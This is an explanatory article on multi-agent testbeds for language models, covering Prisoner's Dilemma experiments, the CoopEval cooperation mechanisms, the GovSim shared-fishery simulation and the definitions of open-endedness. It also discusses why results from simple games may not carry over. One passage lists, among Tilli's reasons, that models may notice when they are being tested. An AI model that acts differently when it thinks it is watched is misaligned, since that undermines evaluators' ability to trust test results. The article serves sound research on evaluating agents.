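# Multi-agent testbeds for language models: simple games, open-ended environments and how their results compare

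## What a multi-agent testbed is and what "open-ended" means

A multi-agent testbed is an environment in which several AI agents act and affect one another while researchers record what happens. The agents discussed here run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some testbeds offer each agent two choices and end after a single move. Others simulate a village or a market for weeks, or connect agents to real websites and customers. Researchers build them because testing a model on its own doesn't show what happens when it has to share, bargain or compete. Most benchmarks still test models on their own; when Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues looked through the hundreds of benchmarks on popular leaderboards in April 2026, they found only two that dealt with multi-agent systems (*CoopEval*, 2026).

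### Agents, scaffolds and environments

A language model by itself turns text into more text. To make it act, engineers wrap it in a program called a scaffold (some papers say "harness"). The scaffold writes the prompt, processes the model's answer, calls tools such as a web browser, keeps track of what has happened, and then repeats the loop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of agent as the model plus the scaffold. A test therefore measures the two together. If one team's scaffold stores the last eight moves and another team's stores none, the same model may well play differently.

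The scaffold connects the model to an environment. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), describes an environment for language-model agents as setting the permissible actions and returning observations and rewards. When there are several agents, each agent's environment includes the others, so it changes whenever they change their behaviour. Many testbeds therefore distinguish the focal agent, the one being evaluated, from a background population of partners and opponents that the designers supply.

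Much also depends on how the agents' interests relate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) places games on a line from shared-goal games, in which whatever helps one player helps the rest, to competitive games such as chess, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The wide range between them consists of mixed-motive interactions, such as a house sale, where the buyer and seller both gain from a deal but disagree about the price. Pure conflict is uncommon, since adding a third player usually gives two of the three some reason to team up. Even among the 144 distinct games with two players and two choices each, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

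### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to a general description

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known mixed-motive game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The four possible outcomes fit in a table, where the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
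| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, a player gets 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting brings one point more either way, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperating. Yet two defectors get 1 point each, while two cooperators get 2 each. Tewolde and colleagues, who use the same numbers, point out that a cooperator gives up one point so that its partner gets two. A social dilemma is any situation like this, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate.

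A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0, but mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switches to defection goes from 2 to 3. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it can still be bad for every player. Experimenters can work out the equilibrium from the table before any agent moves, then compare it with what the agents do.

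Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose a player's partner cooperates until the first defection and never again afterwards. A player who defects gains one extra point now but loses one point in every later round. With the payoffs above, defecting has no expected advantage if the chance of another round after each one is at least one half. This requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they knew, they would have reason to defect in that round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

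Richer environments need a fuller description. One can build it up from the table in steps. A repeated game plays one table again and again. In a stochastic game, as *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) explains, the agents move among a collection of such tables. If each agent also sees only part of the situation, the result is a partially observable stochastic game. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, write it as

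G = ⟨I, S, A, O, Ω, T, R⟩

I is the set of agents, S the set of states the world can be in, A the set of possible combinations of actions, and O the set of possible observations. Ω determines what each agent observes in each state, T gives the probability of each next state after the agents act, and R gives each agent its own reward. If all agents always receive the same reward, they share a goal. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a special case with one state and one step. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives poker, StarCraft and the board game Diplomacy as larger examples.

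Two of these seven items become awkward when the agents are language models. The set A contains every message an agent might write, which nobody can list. R is often a score that the researchers keep, while the agent has only an instruction in words, such as "run this shop well". The formula still describes the kind of environment, but solving it is usually impractical.

### Three meanings of "open-ended"

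In most papers, researchers loosely call an environment open-ended if it has too many goals and possible courses of action to list in advance. More specifically, they mean at least three different things by the term.

The most modest sense of "open-ended" is having a very large but finite set of goals. Tessera and colleagues say in a footnote that they use the term this way for their benchmark, the survival world ALEM, which has a "large, procedurally generated but finite goal space". A program generates a new map and new tasks for each episode, so an agent cannot rely on memorised solutions. But the designers wrote the list of achievements that earn reward, and the score is based on that list.

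A stricter meaning is unbounded novelty. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system's products and tries to predict the next ones. The system is novel if, however much the observer has learned, some later product will be harder to predict than the ones before it. It is learnable if seeing more of the past products makes any given later product easier to predict. Open-endedness requires both. A television showing static is not novel, because the observer soon learns the pattern of the noise and later images are no harder to predict. A television that switches at random between unrelated channels keeps surprising the observer but is not learnable, because past channels don't help predict the next one.

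Under this definition, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, counts as open-ended during its training, even though Go has fixed rules and one way to win. It kept finding strategies that could beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. A huge game world would not count if its inhabitants settled into a routine after the second day. Whether a system counts also depends on how long one watches it. Hughes and colleagues describe an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants as finitely open-ended because its novelty levelled off after about a month.

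The last meaning of "open-ended" is contact with live users and services. The agent writes to real people or spends real money, and nobody can list all its possible actions because nobody designed the world it acts in. Some researchers call tests of this kind open-world evaluations. Live contact doesn't guarantee novelty, since tasks such as answering refund requests can be repetitive, but it does mean that researchers cannot reset the environment. Li and colleagues describe real-world environments as inherently irreproducible and failures in them as exceptionally costly, and give this as a reason to build simulated ones.

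So two papers can both report results from "open-ended" environments and face different problems. In a finite generated world, it may be unclear how much of the world the agents reached. If novelty is unbounded, a scoring scheme written beforehand may not cover the most interesting behaviour. If the environment uses live services, researchers may be unable to repeat a run to compare results.

### One lake at three levels of richness

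Fishing from a shared stock illustrates what an experimenter gains and gives up in moving from a simple game to an open-ended environment. The simplest version is a payoff table. Complexity Explorer, an online teaching site, describes two fishermen at a pond who can each fish normally or over-fish, and notes that the game is identical to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the table above, "cooperate" corresponds to fishing normally and "defect" to over-fishing.

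Suppose a regulator now fines over-fishing by 2 points. Beside a restrained partner, over-fishing yields 1 and restraint yields 2. Beside an over-fisher, over-fishing yields −1 and restraint yields 0, so restraint is now the dominant choice. The experimenter has changed one number and can predict exactly how a payoff-maximising player will respond. If the agents keep over-fishing, the cause is the agents themselves or how they read the instructions, because the game contains nothing else.

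The drawback of this control is that the game has no fish stock that shrinks or regrows, and no player can take slightly too much. The game also matches a real commons less closely than textbooks often imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) shows that a shared pasture, on a natural reading, does not meet the usual conditions for a many-player version of the game. Total welfare can peak well before everyone abstains from grazing, because an unused pasture feeds no one.

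*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a shared lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The program carries out all the catches at once and publishes them, and the agents then talk in ordinary language. The fish left in the lake double, up to the 100-ton limit. The stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons, and a run lasts at most 12 months.

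If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so all five can keep this up for the year and catch 120 tons each. If each takes 12 tons, 40 remain and grow back only to 80, and the safe catch next month falls to 8 tons each. If each takes 20 tons, the lake is empty immediately. The temptation resembles the one in the table, except that an agent can overfish by a little or a lot, and the harm comes later.

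The models of 2024 mostly did badly. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in the fishery and five times in each of two scenarios with equivalent mathematics, a pasture and a polluted river. Eight of the 13 models in their main comparison never kept a resource alive for the full year. Several lasted one month and gained exactly 20 units per agent, which is what agents get if they take everything at the first harvest. GPT-4o did best and kept the resource alive in 8 of its 15 runs. Removing the conversations between agents increased overuse of the resource by 22% for the four strongest models.

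That last comparison is impossible in a bare payoff table, which is one reason to want the richer setting. But conversation is also harder to control and measure. To classify what the agents talked about, Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort each remark into one of eight categories, an early use of what researchers now call an LLM judge. One author checked 100 remarks by hand and agreed with 72% of the labels. Without conversation, the fishery is again a problem a computer can solve. *Kant-Q* (2026) reduces it to eight permitted catches and simple learning programs whose only input is the size of the stock, and in that version the agents find the exact optimum of 120 tons each.

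Later versions have instead expanded what agents can do. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) adds private messages, reports against other agents and bans. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under the result. When fish were abundant, the share of communities that lasted the full run with nobody starving was 52.5% without laws and 75% with them. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each condition had 40 runs and the difference was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for making six such comparisons. These figures also cannot be compared with those from 2024, because Rehm's agents need a minimum catch every round to survive.

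A second experiment of Rehm's seems more informative. Agents who write their own laws decide which questions come to a vote, so the experimenter can't count on seeing the same decision twice. Rehm therefore used a tightly controlled replay to test a pattern found in the free-running simulation. The replay repeatedly put one law from a run's records to the vote with small changes, for 2,382 usable ballots in all. The law expelled a member of the group, and it passed 8% of the time when the preview named the victim and 55% of the time when the expulsion lay in the future.

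Now suppose the lake lies in a persistent world, one that keeps running between sessions and in which agents also mine, build, trade and fight. Agents could divide the work, sell fish for tools, fence off the shore or go into debt, and some of this may be closer to how people manage a fishery than anything in GovSim. But the value of a ton of fish now depends on what it will buy, so the experimenter no longer knows the payoffs and cannot say what the best outcome would have been. Small early differences may also make two runs develop differently. A dilemma may not arise at all, and if an agent doesn't fish, the experimenter may not be able to tell whether it is showing restraint or never found the lake.

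### Validity and reproducibility

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. The results of Piatti and colleagues suggest that GovSim's survival rate measures foresight as well as cooperation. Models that did better on separate tests of reasoning about the lake also kept its fish stock alive for longer, and the closest of these relationships accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. Survival also lengthened by four months on average when the agents' memory included a sentence saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues present this sentence as a prompt to moral reasoning of the form "what if everybody did that?", but it also gives the agents the number they otherwise had to work out. An agent may over-fish because it lacks the capability to work out that number,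 or because it has a propensity to over-fish even when it can, and the two problems call for different remedies.

External validity is the degree to which a finding holds outside the setting in which it was obtained. GovSim contains a small test of this, since its three scenarios share the same mathematics and differ only in their story. The models did better with fish than with sheep or pollution. The researchers suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves one changing quantity, while the others involve two. Because performance dropped when only the story changed, the results give little ground for confident claims about actual fisheries. Richer environments look more like the places where agents will work, which is a reason to hope for better external validity, but resemblance alone does not establish it.

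A study is reproducible if another team can repeat it and get the same result. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) tried this with GovSim in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. They found outdated software and setup files that did not work, which the original team then repaired. With three runs per condition, they confirmed the main finding that large models could sustain the fishery and small ones failed unless they received the extra sentence. They acknowledge that three runs is few, but many simulations are never replicated at all.

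### From Axelrod's tournaments to language-model agents

Experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma are as old as the game. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The first famous testbed for artificial players came three decades later, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs for a tournament. The first drew 14 entries, each match running for 200 rounds, as *Evolutionary games on graphs* records. The second drew 63 and hid the length of the matches. Both times the winner was tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies its opponent's previous move. (Axelrod's payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, in the same order as the 3, 2, 1 and 0 above.)

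The code of the first tournament no longer exists, but Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving programs from the second one working again and ran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns, and a lesser-known entry by Otto Borufsen won most of the rest. They also found that the original field of entrants especially favoured tit-for-tat, while other programs did well against more varied opponents. Even in the simplest kind of testbed, the ranking depended somewhat on luck and a good deal on which other programs were entered.

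*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) traces the fishery problem from Garrett Hardin's pessimistic 1968 account of shared resources to the work of Elinor Ostrom, who showed that real communities often sustain such resources through monitoring and graduated penalties. In 1993, about thirty years before GovSim, a researcher named Turner proposed studying these problems with artificial agents.

Reinforcement learning came in between, with programs that improve by trial and error in pursuit of a reward. Its best-known multi-agent results were in games of pure conflict, such as backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft II. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests that two-player games of this type are popular partly because they are unusually tractable. By 2020 the field was turning towards shared-goal games such as the card game Hanabi and the kitchen game Overcooked, and collections of mixed-motive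 games such as Melting Pot followed.

Tewolde and colleagues observe that earlier agents had to be built for each set of rules, which made it hard to say what "the same" agent would be in a different game. A language model can read new rules in plain English and start playing. The first experiments turned payoff tables into prompts. A 2025 survey by Sun, Wu and colleagues, *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, reports that models such as GPT-4 struggled to choose the best action in these small games but could bluff and build trust in conversational games such as Werewolf. In 2024, GovSim appeared and the Concordia contest tested language-model agents in text-based social dilemmas. Researchers were still using small games in 2026, when Tewolde and colleagues compared ways to sustain cooperation in four payoff tables. That year, Tessera and colleagues sent teams of agents into generated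 worlds where an episode can last 10,000 steps.

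## What payoff-matrix games show about language models

As in the fishing example, a known payoff table allows exact predictions and lets an experimenter change one factor at a time. These games are also easy to repeat, because each move needs only a short prompt. Affonso (2026) collected 826,990 decisions from 25 models across 38 games for *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.

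### Early studies

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round matches in 144 different two-player games. They labelled the two options "F" and "J" so that the names gave no hint of what the options meant. GPT-4 scored well in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, mostly by defecting. After its partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even if the partner cooperated in every later round.

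To test whether GPT-4 had failed to notice the partner's pattern, Akata and colleagues described the pattern to it beforehand. GPT-4 then defected in every round, which earns the most points against such a partner. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it went back to cooperating in the third round. GPT-4 was weaker at coordination. In one game, two players gain by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. People usually solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 did not match a partner who alternated between the options, although it improved when asked to predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

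Other models of the time were more cooperative. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Fontana and colleagues ran 100-round games with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, and all three rarely defected first. Van Duijn and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the models cooperated at least as much as a typical human player. Several studies from 2023 to 2025 also suggested that models were unusually cooperative, but this is no longer true of models in general.

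### CoopEval's four dilemmas

CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, is the most systematic recent study. It tested six models on four social dilemmas. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In another, the public goods game, three players each decide whether to keep a point or put it into a pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.5 and splits it evenly among the players, so contributors get back only half of the point they put in. Everyone ends up with 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 point if nobody does.

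In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns that price minus 2. A seller who names 4 when the other names 5 therefore earns 6 points, and such undercutting leads both sellers down to 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, and the partner, without seeing that choice, decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the partner shares, both get 10 points. If the investor invests and the partner keeps everything, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If the investor holds back and the partner doesn't share, both get 4.

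Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own total points and labelled the actions "A0", "A1" and so on. The model gave a percentage for each action, and the program drew an action at random using those percentages. The researchers ran every match-up three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

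In a single round with no further rules, all the recent models defected nearly always, and most often 100% of the time. Only GPT-4o, released in 2024, cooperated about half the time, though it contributed only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Previous studies had found that reasoning models cooperate less than others, but in CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash defected whether or not it reasoned first. Testing one model both ways isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing two different models, because older non-reasoning models also differ from newer reasoning ones in size and training data, as *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) acknowledges.

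### Newer models in repeated games

Newer models vary widely in how often they cooperate. In Affonso's ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round experiments. Gemini 3 Flash, which defected in CoopEval's single round, cooperated 56.8% of the time in Affonso's game. So a model's cooperation rate in one game can't be assumed to hold in a game with a different number of rounds.

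Affonso also tracked cooperation round by round. All the models knew the tenth round was the last, after which their partner could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, which suggests it had cooperated to keep its partner cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. This might reflect something like a preference for cooperating, but Affonso notes that the model may not have reasoned backwards from the end. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

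Cooperation also shows no common trend across model generations. It rose in Google's Flash models from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% with Gemini 3, but fell in OpenAI's Mini models from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that all of its models fell outside the human range of 20% to 50%, either cooperating far more than people or not cooperating at all. Several of Affonso's models fall inside that range, so this pattern may be a product of the setup.

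Instructions also affect cooperation. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), researchers asked models to write strategies for the repeated game with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Claude 4.6's neutral strategies always cooperated with one another, and its aggressive ones never did.

### Four mechanisms, two of them worked by hand

CoopEval's main question is what would make self-interested models cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues use "mechanism" for a change to the rules around a game that leaves the original actions available and adds no points to the total. They tested four kinds:

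- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players get new partners each round and see their records. In one version they see only what happened in the partner's own games, and in a fuller version they also see the records of the partner's former partners.
- **Mediation:** players may hand their move to a mediator, whose plan everyone knows in advance.
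- **Contract:** players may sign an agreement that attaches payments between them to particular actions.

For repetition, the threshold of one half given earlier comes from a short calculation. Let d be the chance of another round after each one. Against a partner who answers any defection by defecting permanently, a player who always cooperates expects

2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d)

points. A player who defects now gets 3 points, and then 1 in every later round:

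3 + d + d² + … = 3 + d/(1 − d)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 2/(1 − d) ≥ 3 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2d, so d must be at least 1/2. CoopEval set d at 0.8, which makes permanent cooperation worth 10 points and defection worth 7. The threat is believable because, once one player has switched to permanent defection, the other can do no better than defect too. The agents could look back only three rounds, but a defector punished for just three rounds would still lose an expected 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points, more than the 1 point gained by defecting.

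A contract works without any future rounds. Suppose that a player who defects alone must pay t points to the partner. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The table becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| **Player defects** | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

With a transfer of t, cooperating against a cooperator earns 2 and defecting earns 3 − t. Against a defector, cooperating earns t and defecting earns 1. Cooperating is therefore the dominant choice if t is greater than 1. Signing is also in each player's interest, since the contract takes effect only if both sign and it moves them from 1 point each to 2.

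Mediation works in a similar way. A good mediator for this game cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, and it earns 2 points instead of 1 if the partner also delegates.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. But universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so theory doesn't determine which outcome real models will reach.

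### What worked in CoopEval

The mechanisms differed a great deal in the experiments. The table below rescales the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report for each game, so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
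| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation (partner's own games) | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation (fuller records) | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts did best overall and were the only mechanism that worked well in the three-player public goods game. Repetition did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game but poorly in the other two. The trust column measures only how often investors invested, because the two players receive 20 points in total after any investment, whether or not the partner splits them fairly.

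Average scores can also hide which models lose out from cooperation. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B earned 1.78. Claude's result varied widely between repeats, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

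Cooperation dropped when partners changed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the score fell from 0.77 with a fixed partner to 0.41 with new partners whose records were visible, and adding information about those partners' own partners lowered it further. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. With the simpler records, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.54 when the chance of another round fell from 0.9 to 0.7, although a shorter expected game should weaken cooperation.

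In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts are easier to use than reputation because they state the changed incentives openly, whereas reputation requires an agent to interpret a history. Tewolde also cautions that CoopEval compares particular implementations. For example, its reputation systems gave agents no way to agree on what counts as good conduct. Changing partners may not always reduce cooperation. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), small open models cooperated somewhat less with a fixed opponent than with shuffled ones, while people did the reverse.

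Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned more. Without a mechanism, users abandoned GPT-4o and the average score fell to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 0.99. This is encouraging, because it means competition between models need not erode cooperation. But the simulation included only six existing models. New models trained to exploit the mechanisms could change the result, since how well a model does depends on which others are in the pool.

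### Similarity, memory and communication

Other recent experiments add one element to these games. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models how similar they were to their partner, as a score from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Similarity could matter because similar agents may tend to make the same choice. Suppose two players are both about to defect, and if one switches to cooperating, the other switches too with probability b. Switching then earns 2b points on average and staying earns 1, so switching earns more if b is above 1/2. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

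Without a similarity score, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With one, six of the nine models went from complete defection at 0% to complete cooperation, which they reached at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, and never at higher scores. Each setting had only ten samples, so the exact shape of these curves is uncertain.

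A control condition makes the result less reassuring. Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how a partner will play. Of the five models they tested this way, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated such scores as uninformative, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score reached 100%. Many models seem to respond to the word "similar" without checking whether the evidence behind it is relevant. In a less controlled environment, researchers could easily have mistaken this response for sound reasoning about the partner.

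The source of the similarity score also mattered when the researchers calculated real scores. Scores based on how often two models gave the same answers to very hard exam questions were low, and the models earned an average of 1.02 points, barely more than they would have from mutual defection. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers to the same questions, along with the explanations, they rated themselves much more alike and earned 1.62.

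Players need some memory to reward cooperation and punish defection, and extra memory should do no harm, since they can ignore it. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven open models in the same four kinds of game as CoopEval. Copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round, and could see between 0 and 80 past rounds.

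Longer memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with a memory of two rounds and 21% with a memory of 80. Some declines were smaller, such as Mistral-7B's drop from 38% to 35% in the trust game. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher. CoopEval found that memory length had little effect in repeated games, but it compared only windows of two, three and four rounds.

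The decline in cooperation came mainly from what the history contained, rather than from the difficulty of processing a long prompt. Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. One early defection can provoke another, and both then remain in the history for many rounds. Making the models reason in writing often reduced cooperation further. In its worst game, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it answered directly but did so only 7% of the time when it reasoned first.

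Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested the effect of letting each agent send one word before acting. They began with a four-player Stag Hunt, in which players score highest by hunting together but score poorly if they hunt without enough partners. In groups of four different models, cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% with them. Players have little reason to lie in this game, since everyone gains if all hunt.

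Messages were less helpful in a public goods game with punishment. With messages, contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128 tokens, partly because agents paid to punish one another. When Madmoun and Lahlou raised the multiplier on the common pot from 1.6 to 4, messages increased both contributions and payoffs. However, if the pot is divided equally among the four players, as is usual, a multiplier of 4 returns a full token to the contributor for each token contributed, so contributing costs nothing and the game is no longer a social dilemma.

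### What the design can establish and what it assumes

A payoff-matrix experiment can show that changing the rules changed behaviour for the models and prompts tested. CoopEval used the same models and games throughout, so the difference between 0.07 without a mechanism and 0.80 with contracts must come from the contract procedure. It is harder to say which part of the procedure was responsible, because agents proposed contracts, voted on them and decided whether to sign, and any of these steps might have helped. Separating their effects would take further experiments, though these would need few resources.

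The predictions assume that the agent cares only about points. Suppose a player values each of its partner's points as much as w of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 2 + 2w and defecting is worth 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1 + w. In both cases, cooperating is better if w is above 1/2. A moderately generous player therefore faces no dilemma, and it isn't making a mistake when it cooperates.

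CoopEval tries to rule this out by telling models to maximise their own points. But under that instruction, defecting in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is the correct answer. The result is good evidence that recent models can find a dominant action and follow an instruction, but much weaker evidence that they tend to defect when a user has asked for something else.

The mechanisms also rely on a program that observes every action correctly, collects every payment, and carries out a mediator's plan exactly as announced. Outside the experiment, someone has to detect a defection and collect the payment from the defector, and the calculation above doesn't include the cost of doing so.

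Finally, the experiment is based on the assumption that a model's choice is a response to the payoffs, but the wording may also matter, and the model may have seen the game in training. Tewolde and colleagues left the game's name out of the prompt, but in a response they reproduce, Gemini 3 Flash still identifies it as "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma".

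## Why results from simple games may not carry over

A model's cooperation rate in a payoff-table game matters outside the experiment only if it predicts what the model does elsewhere. In Affonso's ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated far more often than GPT-5 Nano. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the same dilemma into stories, such as two defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons, and asked for a single decision. GPT-5 Nano reached the cooperative outcome in 49% of these cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 18%, so Affonso's ranking would have wrongly predicted which model was more cooperative in this setting. The number of rounds changed along with the story, so it is unclear which change reversed the order.

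The Cooperative AI Foundation's essay *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Tilli, makes the general case against relying on simple games. Tilli grants that classic games make it easy to classify a result as cooperative or uncooperative, but gives five reasons why a cooperative result may mean little in the real world: the games are very simple, models react to wording, the games appear in training data, agents may cooperate because they are poor strategists, and models may notice that they are being tested.

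### The games are too simple

GT-HarmBench is useful here because it presents the same types of game in different ways. Cobben and colleagues had GPT-5.1 turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 stories, each built on one of six two-player games. They gave models the story alone, the story with the payoffs written out as numbers, or the payoffs alone. With the story alone, both players cooperated in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, averaged over 15 models. Adding the payoffs to the story made most models more self-interested. The rate of outcomes that maximised total welfare fell by 10.6 percentage points across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a game in which the worst outcome comes when neither side gives way. With the payoffs alone, models reached the equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection, 91% of the time.

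Defenders of simple games can answer that adding a story changes the game. A model that chooses to limit autonomous weapons may be considering the civilians who would die in an accident, whom the payoffs may leave out. If so, a game presented only as a payoff table still correctly measures what models do when only points are at stake. This seems right, but it concedes much of Tilli's point, because agents doing real work will nearly always face dilemmas that come with a story.

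Findings about mechanisms such as contracts may not carry over either. Contracts were the most effective mechanism in CoopEval, but when Cobben and colleagues described binding contracts to models in GT-HarmBench, the rate of socially best outcomes rose by only 3 points, compared with 31 for a mediator. In Chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts, as models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on. Much of the gap between the studies may be due to different definitions of a contract, since CoopEval's contracts attached payments to actions and GT-HarmBench's fixed the actions themselves.

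Apart from its stories, GT-HarmBench is about as simple as a testbed can be, with two players, two options and one move. It shows that a page of context changes behaviour, but does not show how much more behaviour would change if agents had to discover their options, negotiate for weeks or work out for themselves that they faced a dilemma.

### Models react to wording

This objection goes back at least to 2023, when Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari compared how much a game's structure and the story around it influenced language models' play. They found that the story had a strong effect and that the structure affected some models more than others.

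In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller change. They told pairs of agents in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma to be strategic and maximise their payoff, and varied only the format of this instruction. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the instruction was a paragraph of prose and 23.0% when it was a bulleted list. When GPT-5.2 played against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, the same change moved its cooperation rate by only 27 percentage points on average. Presumably two agents that react to each other can turn a slight difference in the first rounds into a large one by the tenth.

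Richer environments have the same problem. An open-ended simulation also gives its agents one description, usually a longer one, of who they are, what they remember and what they may do. Ye and colleagues tested this in a simulated social network of 100 agents, each with a fixed opinion, who posted, replied and reposted for 15 rounds. They switched the agents' descriptions between bullet points and prose and measured how strongly agents interacted with others who shared their opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1.

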